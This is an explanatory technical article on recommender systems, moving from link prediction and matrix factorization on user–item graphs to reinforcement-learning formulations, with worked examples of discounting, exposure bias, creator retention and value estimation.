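# Recommender systems as reinforcement learning on an evolving user–item graph

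## Recommendation as link prediction on a user–item graph

A recommender system is software that selects the few items each user sees from a catalogue too large to browse, such as videos in a feed, products on a shop's front page or posts in a timeline. Engineers usually build it as a predictor, trained on records of past clicks, purchases and views to estimate which items a user is likely to engage with next. But users mostly click on what they are shown, so the recommender's output also shapes the records from which it later learns. A second line of research accounts for this influence by treating the recommender as a controller. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of actions and delayed rewards, trains the controller to select items for the engagement or revenue they bring over months or years. The controller might therefore increase engagement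 or revenue by changing what users like.

### From a graph to a ranked list

A small example shows how the predictor works. Three users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have a choice of four videos, on baking, gardening, football and boxing. Ana has watched baking and gardening, Ben gardening and football, and Chloe football and boxing. In the user–item graph, each user and each video is a point, called a node, and a line, called an edge, joins each user to every video they have watched. The graph is bipartite because its nodes form two groups, users and videos, and every edge runs between the groups.

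Six of the twelve possible edges exist. Recommending a video to Ben means estimating which of Ben's two missing edges, baking or boxing, is more likely to appear. Estimating missing edges is called link prediction. *Graph Learning Approaches to Recommender Systems* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes recommendation in general as link prediction on a user–item graph.

The graph's edges alone give some guidance on what to recommend. Ana and Ben have both watched gardening, and Ben has also watched football, so a path of three edges leads from Ana to football. Boxing is five edges away. Collaborative filtering bases recommendations on shared histories like these, and it works without any description of what the videos contain.

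Most methods turn the paths into numbers. The classic method is matrix factorization, which became dominant between 2006 and 2010, when the Netflix Prize competition rewarded accurate predictions of film ratings. It gives each user u a vector, or embedding, p_u and each item i a vector q_i, each typically a list of 20 to 100 numbers (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). The score of a missing edge between u and i is the inner product of their vectors, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

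s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the recorded interactions. In a made-up example with two numbers per node, the baking video ends up at (0.9, 0.1), gardening at (0.8, 0.3), football at (0.3, 0.8) and boxing at (0.1, 0.9). Among the users, Ana ends up at (1.0, 0.1), Ben at (0.7, 0.7) and Chloe at (0.1, 1.0). Ana's score for football is then 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.38.

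| | Baking | Gardening | Football | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | watched | watched | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 0.70 | watched | watched | 0.70 |
| Chloe | 0.19 | 0.38 | watched | watched |

The recommender sorts each row and shows the items at the top, so Ana gets football and Chloe gets gardening. The first number in a user's vector seems to measure interest in home crafts and the second interest in sport, but no one specified these dimensions. Training finds whatever dimensions fit the data. A user's vector is the model's estimate of that user's taste, meaning how inclined the user currently is to engage with each kind of item.

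The standard design on large platforms today, according to De Pasquale and colleagues, uses two neural networks, one to compute the user's vector and one to compute the item's, from richer inputs such as device and metadata. The two vectors are still usually compared by an inner product. The gain from the newer methods is measurable but not enormous. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that returning to matrix factorization, which Netflix relied on about a decade earlier, would cut engagement on Netflix by 4%.

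### Vectors that change with each interaction

The graph as drawn offers no way to break the tie in Ben's row, but viewing times do. For example, Ben might have watched gardening on Tuesday and football on Thursday, and Chloe might have watched football on Wednesday. A dynamic graph model keeps the time on every edge and revises the vectors as edges arrive.

In the model that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Graph Collaborative Filtering*, propose, each interaction consists of a user, an item, a timestamp and any available features, such as the text of a post. When Ben watches football on Thursday, the model recomputes Ben's vector from three ingredients:

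- "Inheritance" carries over Ben's previous vector, together with the time since Ben's last interaction and any new features.
- "Propagation" brings in the football video's previous vector, on the reasoning that what people have just watched reflects their present interest.
- "Aggregation" brings in the vectors of users who watched the same video earlier, in this case Chloe.

The football video's vector changes at the same moment and in the mirror-image way, with Ben's vector as one ingredient and, through Ben, the vector of the gardening video as another. The model multiplies each ingredient by a matrix of learned weights, adds the three and passes the sum through a fixed function F:

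new vector = F(W₀ · inheritance + W₁ · propagation + W₂ · aggregation)

If the update moves Ben's vector from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.8) and the vectors for baking and boxing don't change, the two items are no longer tied: boxing scores 0.78 and baking 0.62.

Li and colleagues add a stage that projects Ben's vector forward to the time of the next interaction and uses it to predict the next item's vector. Their model then recommends the items closest to that prediction, using distance instead of the inner product. *Dynamic Graph Neural Networks for Sequential Recommendation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the inner product but places a learned matrix between the two vectors. The model's edges also record order (football was Ben's second video, and Ben was that video's second viewer).

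### Testing by hiding the next edge

Researchers test such models on held-out edges. If Ben watched boxing on Friday, they train the model on everything up to Thursday, have it rank items for Ben, and check where boxing appears. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and the average over all held-out edges is the mean reciprocal rank. A simpler measure is the share of held-out items that rank in the top ten.

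Li and colleagues trained on the first 80% of interactions in time order, used the next 10% for validation and tested on the last 10%. On listening records from the music service LastFM, their model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.321, against 0.239 for Jodie, the best earlier model in the comparison. On posts to the forum site Reddit, the two scored almost the same, at 0.726 and 0.724. The likely reason is that Reddit users repeated earlier actions 79% of the time, so a user's own history helps a lot in predicting their next action. LastFM users did so only 8.6% of the time, so the model had to draw on similar listeners. Three datasets are limited evidence for this explanation, but it is consistent with the clear drop in performance on LastFM when the aggregation step was removed.

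The scores depend heavily on which items the hidden item is ranked against. Zhang and colleagues hid each user's latest purchase or review and ranked it against 100 randomly drawn items. On Amazon beauty products, their model placed the hidden item in the top ten 52.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the best competing model. But the full catalogue has 57,289 items, so an item ranked thousandth in it would, on average, have fewer than two of the 100 random items above it and would usually count as a success.

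The shortcut can even change which of two models scores higher. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, compared six dynamic graph models on four datasets. On three of the datasets, at least one pair of models changed order when the test ranked the true item against the full catalogue instead of 20 random items. This is partly because the user has often interacted with the true item before but mostly not with the random ones, so a model that only recognises old pairs can do well without telling apart the items within either group. Yu and Ha recommend ranking against every item wherever the catalogue is fixed and a program can list it. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that random splits of the data and splits by time can also put the same recommenders in substantially different orders.

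### The same graph as a series of decisions

Each of these tests ends once the next edge is ranked. Reinforcement learning deals with a longer sequence, in which an agent repeatedly acts and receives a response, aiming to maximize its total reward over the whole sequence.

In the toy graph, the agent is the recommender. The state is the information available when it acts. This could be the entire graph on Thursday evening, but in practice it is often a summary of one user's history. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a typical summary, a model's encoding of the sequence of items the user has interacted with. The action is the video the recommender shows, such as boxing to Ben. The reward is a number assigned to the response, such as 1 if Ben watches and 0 otherwise, though a platform could instead count minutes or money. Ben's response then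 produces the next state, which may include a new edge.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Show the unwatched video with the highest score" is a policy, so a deployed link predictor already implements one, even if nobody chose that rule for its later effects. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which also includes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

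Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the discounted total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Beginners often confuse reward with value, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls.

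Suppose that, of Ben's two candidates, the boxing video earns 1 point tonight and leads to nothing further, while the baking video earns nothing tonight but opens a series that earns 2 points at his next visit. Boxing then has a value of 1 and baking a value of 2γ, so boxing is the better action when γ is below 0.5 and baking is better when γ is above it. A myopic recommender, with γ = 0, would never show baking, while a long-horizon recommender with γ = 0.9 would value it at 1.8.

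*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fork with the same switching point. It also includes a less intuitive case where one branch is best when γ is very small or very large and the other is best in between, so raising γ does not always shift behaviour in one direction.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a common measure of how far ahead an objective looks. It equals the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step, forever. For γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and for γ = 0.99, the example in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is about 100. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the effective horizon to the time a reward takes to lose half its weight. For γ = 0.99 this is about 69 steps, and a little over a third of the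 weight remains after 100. The horizon in calendar time also depends on how long a step lasts. If each step is one short video, 100 steps may pass in an afternoon, while 100 daily visits take more than three months.

### Edges that exist because the recommender showed the item

Link prediction has states of a kind, but no actions. It treats the graph as something to forecast, much as a meteorologist treats the weather, and takes a missing edge as evidence about taste. Ana has no edge to boxing. Perhaps Ana dislikes boxing, or perhaps the video never reached Ana's screen. Leaving aside items that users find by search, an edge needs two things to happen:

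P(edge) = P(shown) × P(watched, if shown)

The recommender controls the first factor, exposure, and the resulting distortion in the data is called exposure bias. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who sees only ten films. The data can be used to estimate how likely the user is to watch a film given that it was shown, but not how the user would respond to the rest. Many datasets also record clicks but not what else was on the screen, so a film the user saw and skipped looks the same as one the user never saw.

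Popularity figures have the same defect. According to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), the click rate in a recommender's log reflects an item's appeal, but also how the recommender displayed it, who follows its creator and when it circulated. A model fitted to such a log "may learn what the recommender chose to show". *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) covers evidence that an item's record also depends on whether it tended to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives.

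Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it. They also break down the gap in viewing between users who are recommended a title and average users who are not. Prior inclination accounts for 51.3% of the gap, the basic effect of being shown the title for 6.8%, and the extra responsiveness of the users whom the recommender targets for 41.9%. The last two parts, nearly half of the gap, would disappear if the title were not shown. These figures come from a statistical model of choice on one platform, built by a team made up mostly of Netflix employees, although the model's predictions about how viewers switch between titles agreed well with a randomised experiment (a correlation of 0.86).

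Exposure bias affects the tests as well as the training data. If Ben's Friday feed contained boxing and no baking, the hidden edge is unlikely to lead to baking, and a model that imitated the old recommender would score well. This matters because most published studies test on past logs, more than 70% according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

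One remedy is to show some items at random. For *KuaiRand* (2022), researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds on Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 300 million daily users, for two weeks and recorded the responses. Another remedy is to reweight the log by dividing each interaction by the probability that the item was shown. Suppose the recommender showed football to all of 100 users and 20 watched, and showed boxing to a random 10 of them and 5 watched. The raw log has 20 edges for football and 5 for boxing. Reweighting leaves football at 20 but raises boxing to 50, because each boxing edge is divided by 0.1. This estimate depends on accurate probabilities, though, and a recommender rarely picks its 10 viewers at random. If it picked boxing fans, the estimate of 50 would be far too high.

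Both remedies aim at the appeal an item would have had under even-handed exposure. In their standard form, neither accounts for the later effects of showing an item. Huang and colleagues make the related criticism that ordinary reweighting treats each interaction separately, even though earlier recommendations may influence later behaviour. If the recommender shows boxing to Ben on Friday and he watches it, the new edge can pull his vector further towards sport. More sport then rises to the top of Saturday's list, and baking, which began level with boxing, falls lower without ever having been shown.

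## The recommender as a controller of the graph

When baking falls in Ben's list, link prediction treats the drop as evidence about Ben. A controller has to treat it as a result of showing him boxing, because each slate (the list of items on screen at one time) changes the graph, and the graph affects the profit from all later slates. A Markov decision process can describe this if its state covers the whole graph rather than one user's next click.

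### The decision model

The state at time t consists of the graph G_t, which contains every user, item and edge up to that moment, and the users' actual tastes x_t, which the recommender cannot observe and must estimate from the graph. Because x_t is hidden, this is strictly a partially observable Markov decision process, but many authors call it a Markov decision process and treat the estimate as if it were the state. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) states that it does so for ease of exposition.

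The action a_t is a slate for each user who is on the platform at time t. On Friday evening it might be boxing for Ben and football for Ana. Even for a single customer, a shop with 15,000 books and room for three on the page has more than 560 billion sets to choose from.

During the transition to the next state, users respond to their slates, which adds edges, and their tastes shift, partly because of what they have just seen. New users and items arrive every day, as Kazemi, Goel and colleagues (2019) note in a survey of dynamic graphs. Users, items and the items' creators also leave. The recommender influences all of these changes but does not fully control any of them.

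The reward is the profit on the edges that form in the period. Let m_ui be the margin on an edge between user u and item i. For a shop this is price less cost, and for a video service it might be the advertising income from one view. The controller's task is to find the policy π that maximizes the expected discounted sum of profit

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · Σ_{(u,i) ∈ E_t} m_ui ]

where E_t is the set of edges that form at time t.

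### The ranking rule

Let V(s) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the present period and everything after it:

V(s) = max over a of { E[profit now | s, a] + γ · E[V(s′) | s, a] }

Here s′ is the next state. To get from this equation to a ranking, take one slot on Ben's screen and hold everything else fixed. If the recommender puts item i in the slot, Ben buys it with probability p_ui, which adds p_ui · m_ui to the period's expected profit. The next state will also differ from the one that an empty slot would have led to. The value of the empty slot is the same whichever item competes for the place, so subtracting it doesn't change the order of the candidates. What remains is the item's score:

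score(u, i) = p_ui · m_ui + γ · ( E[V(s′) | i in the slot] − E[V(s′) | slot empty] )

The score is the immediate expected profit plus γ times the change in the future value of the graph. If an item affects the future only when the user buys it, the formula shortens to

score(u, i) = p_ui · ( m_ui + γ · D_ui )

where D_ui is the amount by which the new edge raises the value of the graph. An item that Ben ignores can still matter, for instance by annoying him, and then only the longer form will do.

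With equal margins, the rule reduces to link prediction when γ = 0, because the second term vanishes, or at any γ if recommendations don't affect later states. Bandit algorithms, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that many recommenders use, assume that actions cannot affect the state of the environment (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*), so they meet the second condition. In both cases, the recommender ranks by p_ui alone. Because p_ui is the probability of a purchase given exposure, the equivalent link predictor is one corrected for exposure bias.

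If all items had equal margins and every sale raised the value of the graph by the same amount, each score would be p_ui times the same constant, and the ranking would again match the link predictor's. With equal margins, a long horizon therefore changes the ranking only to the extent that items differ in how much their sale raises the graph's value.

### Two items and a discount factor

Suppose a shop has one recommendation slot and two candidate items. Item A sells with probability 0.5 for a profit of $1. Item B sells with probability 0.3, also for $1, but a sale of B adds $0.20 of profit in every later period, perhaps because B is a printer that needs ink. A link predictor would pick A because it is more likely to sell.

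A's score is 0.50 at any γ. For B, the later profit from one sale is

0.20 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.20 × γ/(1 − γ)

which comes to $1.80 at γ = 0.9. Three showings in ten lead to a sale, so the expected later profit is 0.3 × 1.80 = 0.54, and B is worth 0.30 + 0.54 = 0.84 against 0.50. The two items tie when γ is about 0.77.

| γ | Score of A | Score of B | Item shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
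| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | A |
| 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.84 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 6.24 | B |

At γ = 0.99, about 95% of B's score comes from later profit. The shop can measure the 0.3 within days, but it needs many periods of sales to learn whether the $0.20 estimate is right. At γ = 0.9, B scores higher only if the true figure is above roughly 7 cents.

The table is also calculated as if this slot were the only chance to show either item. If the shop can show the other item in the next period, showing B and then A is worth 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.29, and showing A and then B is worth 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.84 = 1.256. B should still go first, but the gain is about 3 cents instead of 34, because showing A first only postpones the ink money by one period.

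### The bookshop trial

The case for treating recommendation as a decision problem is more than twenty years old. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005) argued for it with an example much like the printer. An electronics site can suggest a video camera, which the customer buys with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, with probability 0.6. The camera may be the better suggestion even if it also earns less per sale, because camera owners go on to buy accessories. An earlier project had already used a Markov decision process for recommendation, modelling shoppers walking through an airport, but Shani and colleagues ran theirs in a working shop, the Israeli online bookseller Mitos.

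In the shop's records, customers who bought novels by Roger Zelazny, a science fiction author fond of mythological themes, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu mythology, but buyers of mythology books did not appear to go on to Zelazny. A model that records only which books the same people own would miss this difference in direction. For a controller, the difference means that selling a Zelazny novel has a future value that selling a mythology book lacks.

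In the Mitos system the state was the customer's last three purchases and the action was a book to recommend. The customer could then buy that book, another book or nothing, and the reward was net profit. Reinforcement learning normally starts with random behaviour, which no shop would accept, so Shani and colleagues began with a purchase model fitted to data from before the site had recommendations. They assumed that recommending a book raises its chance of being bought in proportion to its chance without the recommendation, and they corrected the estimates every two or three weeks using customers' responses. To keep the computation manageable, they stored only sequences that had some support in the data, about 89,000 of the trillions of possible three-book states.

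They scored each book r in state s by

Δ(s, r) = [ P(buy r | recommended) − P(buy r | not recommended) ] × V(state after buying r)

This is close to the ranking rule above, but uses the increase in the chance of a sale instead of the chance itself. The difference matters when customers also find items without recommendations, because a bestseller they would buy anyway scores near zero. Shani and colleagues proved that picking the books with the highest Δ gives the best slate if the books on it don't affect one another's chances of selling. They doubted that this condition always holds, since a reasonably priced cookbook may look like a bargain beside several expensive ones.

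In simulated sessions, the optimal policy earned 118.5 shekels of discounted profit, compared with 117.0 for recommending the most likely purchase and 116.1 for maximizing immediate profit. It thus earned 1.3% more than recommending the most likely purchase, even though the simulation used the same model for which the policy was optimal. Books at Mitos seem to have differed little in the later purchases they led to. Shani and colleagues observed that profit hardly varied from state to state.

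The live test, which randomly assigned the site's customers to the decision model or the purely predictive one, gave a far larger figure. Profit per session was 28% higher with the decision model. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two systems were equally good. Customers given the decision model bought 6.8% more items at prices 4% higher, a combined increase of about 11%. The profit figure excludes each session's first purchase, which would enlarge any difference in the rest and may explain part of the gap between 11% and 28%. The trial is good evidence that a shop could run such a system in 2003, though it is only weak evidence of how much the longer horizon was worth.

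The horizon was also short by current standards. Each step was a purchase rather than a day, and Shani and colleagues used discounting mostly for mathematical convenience. A book dropped out of the state after three more purchases, so the model could represent its later effects only through the purchases in between.

### Where the later profit comes from

In the printer example, the extra $0.20 was an assumption. On a platform, an edge can bring later profit through the user who forms it or through other people.

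One route is the user's own taste. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling*, compare two news stories that a reader is equally likely to click, a thunderstorm alert and a piece about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. After the alert the reader has probably had enough of the storm, but the other story may lead to more reading about basketball. The camera owner's new wish for a lens is a taste shift in the same broad sense. Zhan and colleagues use a typical equation for this in their simulator:

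v_u ← v_u + δ · r · v_i

The user's taste vector v_u moves along the item's topic vector v_i. The size of the move depends on how much the user liked the item (r) and how easily this user's tastes change (δ). Since the policy picks the item, a long-horizon objective can reward choosing an item for how it shifts the user's tastes.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence for such dynamics from MovieLens and Yahoo! Music, two public sets of ratings. Users tended to rate an item higher after a run of items they had rated well. But generous raters produce more such runs than harsh raters do, so the pattern could appear even if nobody's taste changed.

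An edge also gives the recommender information about the user, but seeking that information can drive the user away. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models this conflict with anonymous users who leave at the first recommendation they dislike. The state is the recommender's belief about the user's type. The main example has two equally common user types and two content categories. Type 1 likes the first category with probability 0.95, and type 2 likes it with probability 0.10. For the second category, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81, respectively.

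A myopic recommender shows the second category, because a random user likes it 80% of the time and the first only 52.5%. A like for the second category reveals almost nothing about the user, so the recommender never switches and averages 4.01 likes per session. A like for the first category raises the probability that the user is type 1 from 50% to 90%, and the chance of another like to 87%. Always showing the first category averages 9.55 likes per session, the best possible result. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases of their model the ratio between the optimal and the myopic result can be arbitrarily large.

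The optimal policy in this example never changes its recommendation, so the whole gain comes from retaining type 1 users, who stay for 19 likes on average instead of fewer than 4. The policy effectively gives up type 2 users, who are half the audience and whose average falls from 4.3 likes to 0.1.

Departures can also change who arrives. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In each period, the platform serves 50% of one group and 40% of the other. Users it doesn't serve leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share of users. This modest difference in treatment eventually reduces the less-served group to a small part of the population.

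An edge affects other users through the shared vectors. Suppose Ben watches boxing, and retraining moves the boxing video's vector a tenth of the way towards Ben's, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.16, 0.88). Ana's score for boxing rises from 0.19 to 0.25, although Ana has done nothing and Ana's real taste hasn't changed. This spillover is therefore useful only if the new score is more accurate. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) analyses the favourable case, in which every user and every item belongs to a hidden type. One person's response to an item then helps the system judge that item for everyone else. People also influence their friends and followers directly, so an edge can affect other users that way too.

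Finally, a recommender can change the graph by affecting the supply of items. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) give an example of a platform with six users and three creators. A creator quits after any period with fewer than two viewers. With the example's small quantity ε set to 0.1 here, sending every user to the best-matching creator yields a total satisfaction of 10.2 in the first period but leaves the third creator with one viewer. That creator quits, the viewer gets nothing of value from the two who remain, and the total is 8.2 in every later period.

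Alternatively, the recommender can send two of the users to a creator who suits them slightly less, which lowers each user's satisfaction by 0.2. The three creators then keep two viewers each, and total satisfaction stays at 9.8. With these numbers, the second plan is better whenever γ is above 0.2. The objective counts only the users' satisfaction, so the creator's survival is a by-product.

### Coupled equations for users, recommender and creators

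Control engineers have a standard way to write down a system of this kind. De Pasquale and colleagues give each of the three parties an internal state x and an output y. For users, the state is their tastes and the output is what they do, such as a click or a purchase:

x^u_{t+1} = f^u(x^u_t, y^r_t)  y^u_t = g^u(x^u_t, y^r_t)

The function f^u describes how tastes change and g^u how users respond, and both depend on the recommendations y^r. The recommender and the creators have equations of the same form. A version that fits the graph model is:

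x^r_{t+1} = f^r(x^r_t, y^u_t, y^c_t)  y^r_t = g^r(x^r_t)

x^c_{t+1} = f^c(x^c_t, y^r_t, y^u_t)  y^c_t = g^c(x^c_t)

The recommender's state x^r contains the graph and the fitted vectors, f^r is the training procedure, and g^r is the policy. The creators' state x^c might include their satisfaction and plans, and their output is new content. Each party's output is an input to the others, so the equations have to be solved together.

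In this formulation, retraining is part of the system under control. People who build link predictors usually think of f^r as a way to measure tastes more accurately, but in the coupled system it also determines how strongly Ben's click on Friday affects everyone's slates on Saturday.

De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the creator loop with three creators and three groups of users, two of 100 people and one of 10. Creator 1 suits both large groups, with a relevance of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Creator 2 suits the small group equally well and the second large group less so (0.4), and hardly anyone likes Creator 3. A creator with less than about 10% of all exposure is likely to quit. If the recommender shows everyone their favourite creator, Creator 2 gets 10 of the 210 showings and probably leaves, and the small group's best remaining option has a relevance of 0.2.

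They use the example to argue that guaranteeing creators some exposure can increase engagement over time. The case is close when judged by total engagement. Suppose that 10% is a sharp cut-off. To keep Creator 2, the platform must switch 11 people in the second large group away from Creator 1, which loses 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 per period. The small group gains 10 × 0.7 = 7 per period, starting one period later, so the switch raises total discounted engagement if γ is above about 0.79. If the small group had seven members instead of ten, the loss would be 7 and the gain 4.9, and the switch would lower the total at any discount factor. A long horizon therefore favors keeping a niche creator only when the audience's gain per period exceeds the loss elsewhere.

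Their long-run objective has the same form as the one for the graph, a discounted sum over time subject to an equation for how the state changes. But the state in their worked version consists of only two numbers, the shares of active users in two groups, so a planner can search for the best policy directly. They concede that validated models of how users and creators respond are scarce, so anyone who uses the equations still has to find f^u and f^c. They also concede that the models behind today's recommenders are far less reliable than those in classical control engineering.

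### One small problem per user

Few systems attempt anything like the full model. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz describe platforms as ecosystems that connect users, creators and advertisers, but write that most research, and most recommenders of practical importance, optimize myopically for one user at a time. Recommenders based on reinforcement learning optimize over a longer horizon, but usually still for a single user. In *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for very large platforms, each episode follows one user and ends when that user exits. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) likewise defines the state, action, reward and transition for one user's series of requests.

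*Planning over Matrix-Factorization MDPs for Candidate Generation* (2026) stays especially close to matrix factorization. The state is one user's vector together with the uncertainty about it, and a closed formula updates both after each item the user consumes. The order of recommendations matters because the first item changes the state the recommender uses to score the second. The item vectors stay fixed, however, so when Ben watches boxing, only his state changes.

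The main reason is the number of possible graphs. Even the toy graph's twelve possible edges allow 4,096 different graphs, and ten users and ten items allow more than 10^30. Ben's row has only 16 versions, but even a single user's state can become unwieldy because, according to *RecoMind*, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of history that the state covers.

The other reason is that a platform has millions of user histories from which to estimate how a person responds, but only one history of its whole graph. It can't rerun the past year with a different policy to see whether more creators would have stayed. It must also fill each slate within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to forecast the effect on everyone else.

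Splitting the problem loses nothing if each user's responses, tastes and departure depend only on that user's own history and slates. In that case the value of the graph is the sum of the values of its users,

V(s) = Σ_u V_u(s_u)

and the best policy for the whole is to do the best for each. Taste and retention fit this picture reasonably well, as does information about the user. So a per-user system can still gain by changing what its users like. Spillover and the supply of creators don't fit. The policy goes on causing those effects, but its objective doesn't count them.

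The omitted effects can be large in total even when they are too small to detect in any one user's history. Suppose one recommendation raises the later profit from each of a million similar users by a thousandth of a cent. The total is $10, ten times the margin on item A, but a model trained on one user at a time would not detect it. The effects also appear as unexplained drift. Because all users share one set of item vectors and one pool of creators, Ben's prospects depend partly on what the policy shows other people, which Ben's state doesn't record.

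*Multi-User Contextual Cascading Bandits for Personalized Recommendation* (2025) defines the state as the collection of individual user states, but this captures effects between users only if the state transitions include them. Mladenov and colleagues instead solve directly for the best steady state, without modeling how the system reaches it. They match users to creators under the condition that every creator in use gets enough viewers. This accounts for all users at once, but it assumes that the recommender knows everyone's tastes and that those tastes never change.

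De Pasquale and colleagues propose two controllers that run at different speeds. The slow one sets targets for how much exposure each group of items should receive over weeks or months. The fast one ranks items for each user as usual, but adds a bonus to items from any group that has fallen behind its target, in proportion to the shortfall. This keeps the fast controller simple and reduces the problem of controlling the whole graph to choosing a few targets.

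Zhan and colleagues keep a single user in the state and add every creator on the platform. Each recommendation then has one winner among the creators and many losers, so a complete score would need a forecast for all of them, which they consider intractable on large platforms. To avoid it, they assume that a creator who misses out reacts in the same way whoever appears instead. The terms for the losers then drop out of the comparison, just as the empty slot did in the ranking rule, and the score becomes

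(1 − λ) × (value to the user) + λ × (creator's value if shown − creator's value if not shown)

A neural network estimates the difference in the second bracket by comparing the creator's history with the same history without the recommendation. If creators' satisfaction has diminishing returns, as Zhan and colleagues generally assume, the difference is largest for little-known creators, for whom one more recommendation may determine whether they stay.

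The designer picks the weight λ. The graph model has no such weight, because a creator's value in it is the later profit that their items bring in from all users. When the state includes only one user, the calculation leaves out that profit, and λ has to substitute for it.

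## How long-horizon recommenders are trained, and what platforms report

Even for one user at a time, the ranking rule depends on how much showing an item now will increase the user's future value. Logs don't contain this quantity, so platforms estimate it from records of past recommendations. Each record holds the user's state s, the item a they were shown, the reward r and the user's next state s′. An older recommender chose those items, so the records contain plenty of data on the choices it usually made but little on others.

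### Encoding the graph as a state

The state has to summarize the part of the graph around a user as a list of numbers. *Interactive Recommender System via Knowledge Graph-enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2020) does this with the help of a second graph, called a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links. For example, a link connects the director Christopher Nolan to the film *Inception*, so two films by the same director are two links apart. In the toy example, the football and boxing videos might both link to a node for sport.

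Their system, KGQR, gives every node of the knowledge graph a vector e and recomputes it from the average of its neighbours' vectors, ē:

new e = ReLU(W · ē + B · e)

Training sets the matrices W and B, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhou and colleagues applied this update twice, which is enough for football to influence boxing's vector through the sport node. A recurrent neural network then processes the vectors of the items the user has clicked, one at a time, and keeps a running summary. For Ben, it would process gardening and then football, and its final summary would be his state. KGQR also uses the knowledge graph to narrow the choice, scoring only items within two links of something the user has clicked.

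KGQR's main benefit was faster learning. In simulators that Zhou and colleagues built from book and film ratings, it needed 0.40 million interactions for books and 0.33 million for films to reach an average reward of 2.0. The quickest competitor needed about 2.4 million for each. KGQR's final reward was only 3.2% higher than the best competitor's for books and 5.3% higher for films. The simulators also added a bonus to the reward for runs of liked items, so planning ahead was bound to help to some extent.

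New items are a problem for any such system because they have no record of rewards. In *The Adaptive Q-Network for Recommendation Tasks with Dynamic Item Space*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of an item's characteristics instead of the item. A new boxing video then starts with an estimate based on similar older videos. They take the vectors that represent these characteristics from a click-prediction model and freeze them, because they found that reinforcement learning could make good vectors worse. On two public datasets, with no items shared between training and testing, they report better results than the existing methods they compared.

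### Estimating long-run value

Nobody can wait for all the future rewards to arrive before updating a model. Temporal-difference methods use the model's own estimate for the next state as a stand-in for everything that comes later. One of them, SARSA, moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the item that the old recommender actually showed next. Q-learning assumes that the best item came next:

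y = r + γ · max over i of Q(s′, i)

The baking video earns no points at first but opens a series worth 2 points at Ben's next visit. Once the model has learned the value of the series, the video's target at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the current estimate is 0 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is 0.18, and further records bring it closer to 1.8. If the old recommender had shown Ben something worthless on his next visit, SARSA would have used 0 where Q-learning used 2. This is because SARSA estimates an item's value under the recommender that produced the log, while Q-learning estimates its value under the best possible recommender.

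Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overestimate the best item's value. If ten items are all worth 1 and the model's errors are random, the highest of the ten estimates is probably well above 1, and training carries that error back into the value estimates for earlier states. KGQR reduces the problem by using one network to choose the best item and a slowly updated copy of that network to estimate the item's value.

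SARSA has no such maximum and estimates the value of the old policy, which the platform can use to improve that policy. A new policy that picks the item with the highest Q in each state does at least as well as the old one from every state, provided that the estimates are right. The platform can then collect new logs with the new policy and repeat the step.

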